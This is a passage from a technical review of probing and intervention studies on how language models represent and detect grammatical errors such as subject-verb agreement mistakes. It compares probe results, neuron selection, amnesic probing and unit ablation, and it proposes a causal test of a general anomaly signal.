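These results fit Wu and Ettinger's suggestion that anomalies affecting a larger part of the sentence are easier to detect. But distortion doesn't measure detection, because it can't indicate which of the two sentences is wrong. The formula gives the same value if the original and altered sentences are swapped.

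### Tokens: finding the faulty word

Davis, Bryant and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for targeted syntactic knowledge through grammatical error detection*, trained linear probes to label every token as correct or as an agreement error, so a successful probe has to locate the faulty verb as well as detect an error. They trained a separate probe for each of the twelve layers of each model, using real errors from either 1,936 sentences in essays by learners of English or five samples of the same size from corrections to Wikipedia articles. They first corrected all other types of error, leaving only agreement errors. They tested the probes only on controlled examples, such as "The farmer near the parents smile".

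They report F1, which combines the share of flagged words that are errors with the share of errors that the probe finds. Their baseline flags every verb. In sentences with one verb, half of these flags are correct and the baseline finds every error, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Over the whole test set, where many sentences have several verbs, the baseline scores 0.43. The table gives the score at each model's best layer.

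| Model | Learner essays | Layer | Wikipedia corrections | Layer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ELECTRA | 0.95 | 9 | 0.89 | 10 |
| BERT | 0.89 | 12 | 0.73 | 12 |
| RoBERTa | 0.80 | 5 | 0.70 | 5 |
| XLNet, reading in both directions | 0.59 | 6 | 0.51 | 6 |
| XLNet, reading in one direction | 0.48 | 3 | 0.43 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 0.45 | 6 | 0.48 | 6 |

ELECTRA's lead is unsurprising because it learned to spot replaced words in its original training. In BERT and ELECTRA, the probes barely beat the baseline in the first five layers and did much better from layer 8 on. In RoBERTa, they did best at layer 5, close to the layers where Li, Zhu and colleagues first saw wrong word forms produce unusual vectors in the same model.

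BERT's best score fell from 0.89 to 0.73 when the training text was Wikipedia corrections. Davis and colleagues conclude that BERT does not encode agreement errors robustly. The corpora may also differ in quality, since a program extracted the Wikipedia corrections. Sentence structure also mattered, as RoBERTa's probes did well on simple sentences but worse when a phrase such as "near the parents" separated the subject from the verb.

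The choice of verbs mattered less. When Davis and colleagues removed all the test verbs except "to be" from BERT's training sentences, F1 fell by at most about 0.05, and only with the smallest training set. With four or eight times as many sentences, F1 generally did not change. The probes must therefore have learned something more general than a list of suspicious verb forms.

The low scores for GPT-2 don't prove that its vectors lack information about agreement errors. Only about 4% of the words in the learner sentences are errors, so a probe can achieve a low training loss while flagging very few words. The probe's cut-off may then be too strict for the test set, where errors are far more common. AUC would show whether the cut-off causes the low scores. Li and Kim balanced their classes and found a grammaticality signal in GPT-2 models at the word where the error becomes clear.

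The study compared three tokens in each sentence: the one where the error becomes clear, the one just before it, and the last. In "These dogs likes to jump.", these are "likes", "dogs" and the full stop. All 25 models showed a signal at the faulty word and at the last token, but not at the token before the error, where probes stayed within about three points of the null probes.

The absence of a signal before the error is a useful check only for pairs that already differ before the critical word. Many pairs are identical up to that word, and because these models process text from left to right, their vectors are identical up to that point too. For example, "These dogs like" and "These dogs likes" have the same vectors at "dogs". When the wording differs earlier, the absence of a signal shows that a difference in wording alone was not enough for the probe to succeed.

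The signal also seems to become more general by the end of the sentence. At the faulty word, probes were 14.0 points more accurate on the grammatical phenomenon they were fitted to than on others. At the final punctuation mark, the difference was 6.6 points. The model may first detect a specific mismatch, such as a plural subject with a singular verb, while the vectors at later words mainly encode that something was wrong. But the vector at the faulty word also contains much more information about that word, which could help a probe on the phenomenon it was fitted to and hurt it on others.

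### Neurons: a few are enough, but many will do

Wang and colleagues asked how few neurons a probe needs. They joined the final token's vectors from all layers and trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes most of them to exactly zero. They strengthened the penalty until only a chosen share of neurons remained, then trained an ordinary probe on those. The smallest share was 0.01%, or about ten neurons, though the models' dimensions imply a range from about 4 in Llama-3.2-1B to 16 in Gemma-2-9B.

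Probes on these few neurons still worked well on BLiMP, but probes on randomly chosen neurons also performed well above chance, averaged over 30 random sets. The selected neurons' advantage over random ones was largest when the sets were smallest. The selected neurons came from many layers but were concentrated in the last layer.

One would expect this if many neurons each contain a weak trace of the signal. Suppose every neuron is on average 0.3 standard deviations higher for grammatical sentences, with independent noise. One neuron then classifies 56% of sentences correctly, ten together 68%, and a hundred 93%, whichever neurons one picks. A working probe on ten neurons therefore does not show that the model stores the information in those ten. The L1 penalty also tends to keep only one of several neurons with similar values, so the probe could select different neurons if trained on another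 sample of sentences.

*Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) had earlier reported a similar result for phrase structure. A relatively small subset of neurons was enough for its classifiers, which performed almost equally well whether those neurons were ranked most important, ranked least important, or chosen at random.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues looked for units that respond to particular errors, rather than for the smallest set of units that supports a probe. For each of BLiMP's 67 contrasts, they selected the 1% of units whose activation sizes differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Repeating the selection on the other half of the sentences gave 63% to 95% of the same units, depending on the contrast. With randomly relabelled grammatical sentences, the overlap was about 1%. The strongest responses therefore have stable locations,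 although weaker traces are widespread.

No unit belonged to the top 1% for all 67 contrasts. The most general one, in Gemma-3-4B, appeared for 52 of them.

### Information that a model does not use

A probe is separate from the model, so it can recover information from a vector even if the model's later computation doesn't use that information. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, and only the first encodes the subject's number. If the model's choice between "is" and "are" depends only on the second, a probe could recover the subject's number perfectly even though the model doesn't use it to choose the verb.

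Li and Kim found that their probes detected some grammatical contrasts better than string probabilities did. They infer that grammatical information in the vectors does not necessarily reach the model's output.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a direct test: erase the information from the vectors, let the model continue its computation, and measure how its predictions change. If a linear probe has the direction w, the simplest way to erase what it reads from a vector h is

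h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

With h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 0), the result is h′ = (0, 1). If the model's score for "are" is the second coordinate, it stays at 1, so the model was not using the erased information. If the score is the sum of the coordinates, it falls from 4 to 1. In practice, a second probe can often find the same property along another direction, so researchers repeat the step until linear probes fail.

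The formula resembles the one in Li and Kim's test for plausibility, but Li and Kim removed a direction from their probe and left the model's vectors unchanged. Their test therefore shows what the probe responds to, while amnesic probing shows what the model's predictions depend on.

*Amnesic Probing* showed that high probing accuracy does not guarantee that the model uses the probed property. Erasing the property can also harm predictions simply by damaging the vectors, so a fair comparison removes the same number of random directions. If predictions change much more after the targeted erasure than after the random one, that is good evidence that the model uses the property.

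### Erasing and reversing grammatical number

Subject-verb agreement is the best-studied case. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri and colleagues found that linear probes could recover the number of nouns and verbs almost perfectly from every layer of BERT, and that BERT encodes number along different directions for nouns and verbs. These results could not show which encodings BERT uses, so they intervened on the vectors.

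Davis and colleagues report that erasing number from the nouns harmed BERT's choice of verb form only up to layer 8. A probe can still read number from the nouns in later layers, but the model no longer seems to need it there. Lasri and colleagues suggest that the information has moved to other positions by then. Results from Davis and colleagues' token probes fit this account, since the probes began to detect faulty verbs in BERT reliably at about the same depth.

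A stronger intervention replaces the information with its opposite. If one direction separates singular from plural subjects, a researcher can move a singular subject's vector to the plural side and check whether the model now predicts a plural verb. Random damage might make the model less accurate, but it should not consistently produce this particular mistake.

*Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) describes such an experiment with BERT. Changing BERT's vectors along the direction for subject number predictably affected its choice of verb form. Information about number started at the subject and at other words that reveal its number, spread to further positions in the middle layers, and reached the position of the missing verb in the upper layers. These results are strong evidence that BERT uses a linear encoding of number. A failed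 intervention would be weaker evidence against one, because the method might have missed the direction the model uses.

These studies concern the subject's grammatical number, which a model needs to choose the right verb form. They do not test whether the model uses information that a verb already in the sentence is wrong.

### Switching off units

For each BLiMP contrast, Kryvosheieva and colleagues used half of the sentence pairs to find the 1% of units that responded most strongly to errors. They then set those units to zero and compared string probabilities on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 points when they zeroed a random 1% of units.

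| Model | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---:|
| GPT2-XL | 4.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.92 |
| Falcon3-3B | 5.28 |
| Phi-4-mini | 5.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 20.91 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.72 |

Gemma and Mistral account for much of the effect. The mean drop in the other five models was 3.9 points, and the results for DeepSeek were inconsistent. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relation between how consistently they could locate the units for a contrast and how much switching those units off affected the model. A unit's stable response to an error therefore doesn't reliably show that the unit matters to the model's choice.

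They also summarise a study by Duan and colleagues (2025), who scored units by how strongly they separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for one phenomenon relative to others. Switching off the highest-scoring units raised the model's perplexity on grammatical sentences, meaning it predicted their words less well. This shows that the units matter for processing language, but losing many kinds of information, not only grammatical information, could raise perplexity.

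A random 1% of units may be too weak a control for the same reason, since highly active units could be more important for everything the model does. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports a better-matched comparison in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers disturbed 1% of the neurons in each layer, chosen by a measure of "entanglement". For the control, they disturbed enough of the least entangled neurons to raise perplexity by the same amount, which took 30% of all neurons. Disturbing the selected 1% hurt performance on a grammar benchmark more, so general damage to prediction can't explain the whole effect.

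### The missing test of a general anomaly signal

Nobody appears to have published a causal test of a general anomaly signal. Wang and colleagues only read the signal from the vectors, and Li and Kim leave its causal connection to syntactic representations for future work. The unit studies intervened on the models, but they selected units separately for each phenomenon.

The unit studies also don't show whether the model uses a record of a past error, and testing more contrasts wouldn't settle this. In a left-to-right model, the probability of "ride" after "A man" depends only on vectors from before the error, so it can't reflect a signal that an error has occurred. If switching off a unit makes "ride" more probable, the unit probably helps the model predict the correct form, which doesn't require a record of an error. A sentence's total probability also includes the words after the error,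 where such a record could matter, but the published averages don't separate the probabilities of those words from the rest.

A better test would use only predictions made after an error. Wu and Ettinger suggested that a model might benefit from noticing anomalies because irregularities tend to occur together in real text. If so, a word-order error in one sentence should make an agreement error in the next more likely.

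A researcher could give a model the sentence "She wore a scarf yellow", followed by "The keys to the cabinet", and measure the probability of "is" relative to "are". The control passage would begin with "She wore a yellow scarf". If the error in the first sentence raises the relative probability of "is", the researcher could erase the general anomaly direction from that sentence's vectors and measure again. If the model relies on this direction, the increase should disappear, but it should remain if the researcher instead erases a random direction that affects ordinary predictions equally. Moving the correct sentence's vectors towards the anomalous side should make "is" more probable.

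If the first measurement shows no increase, the model could still use the signal for something else, such as answering whether a sentence is grammatical. The same erasure would test that.
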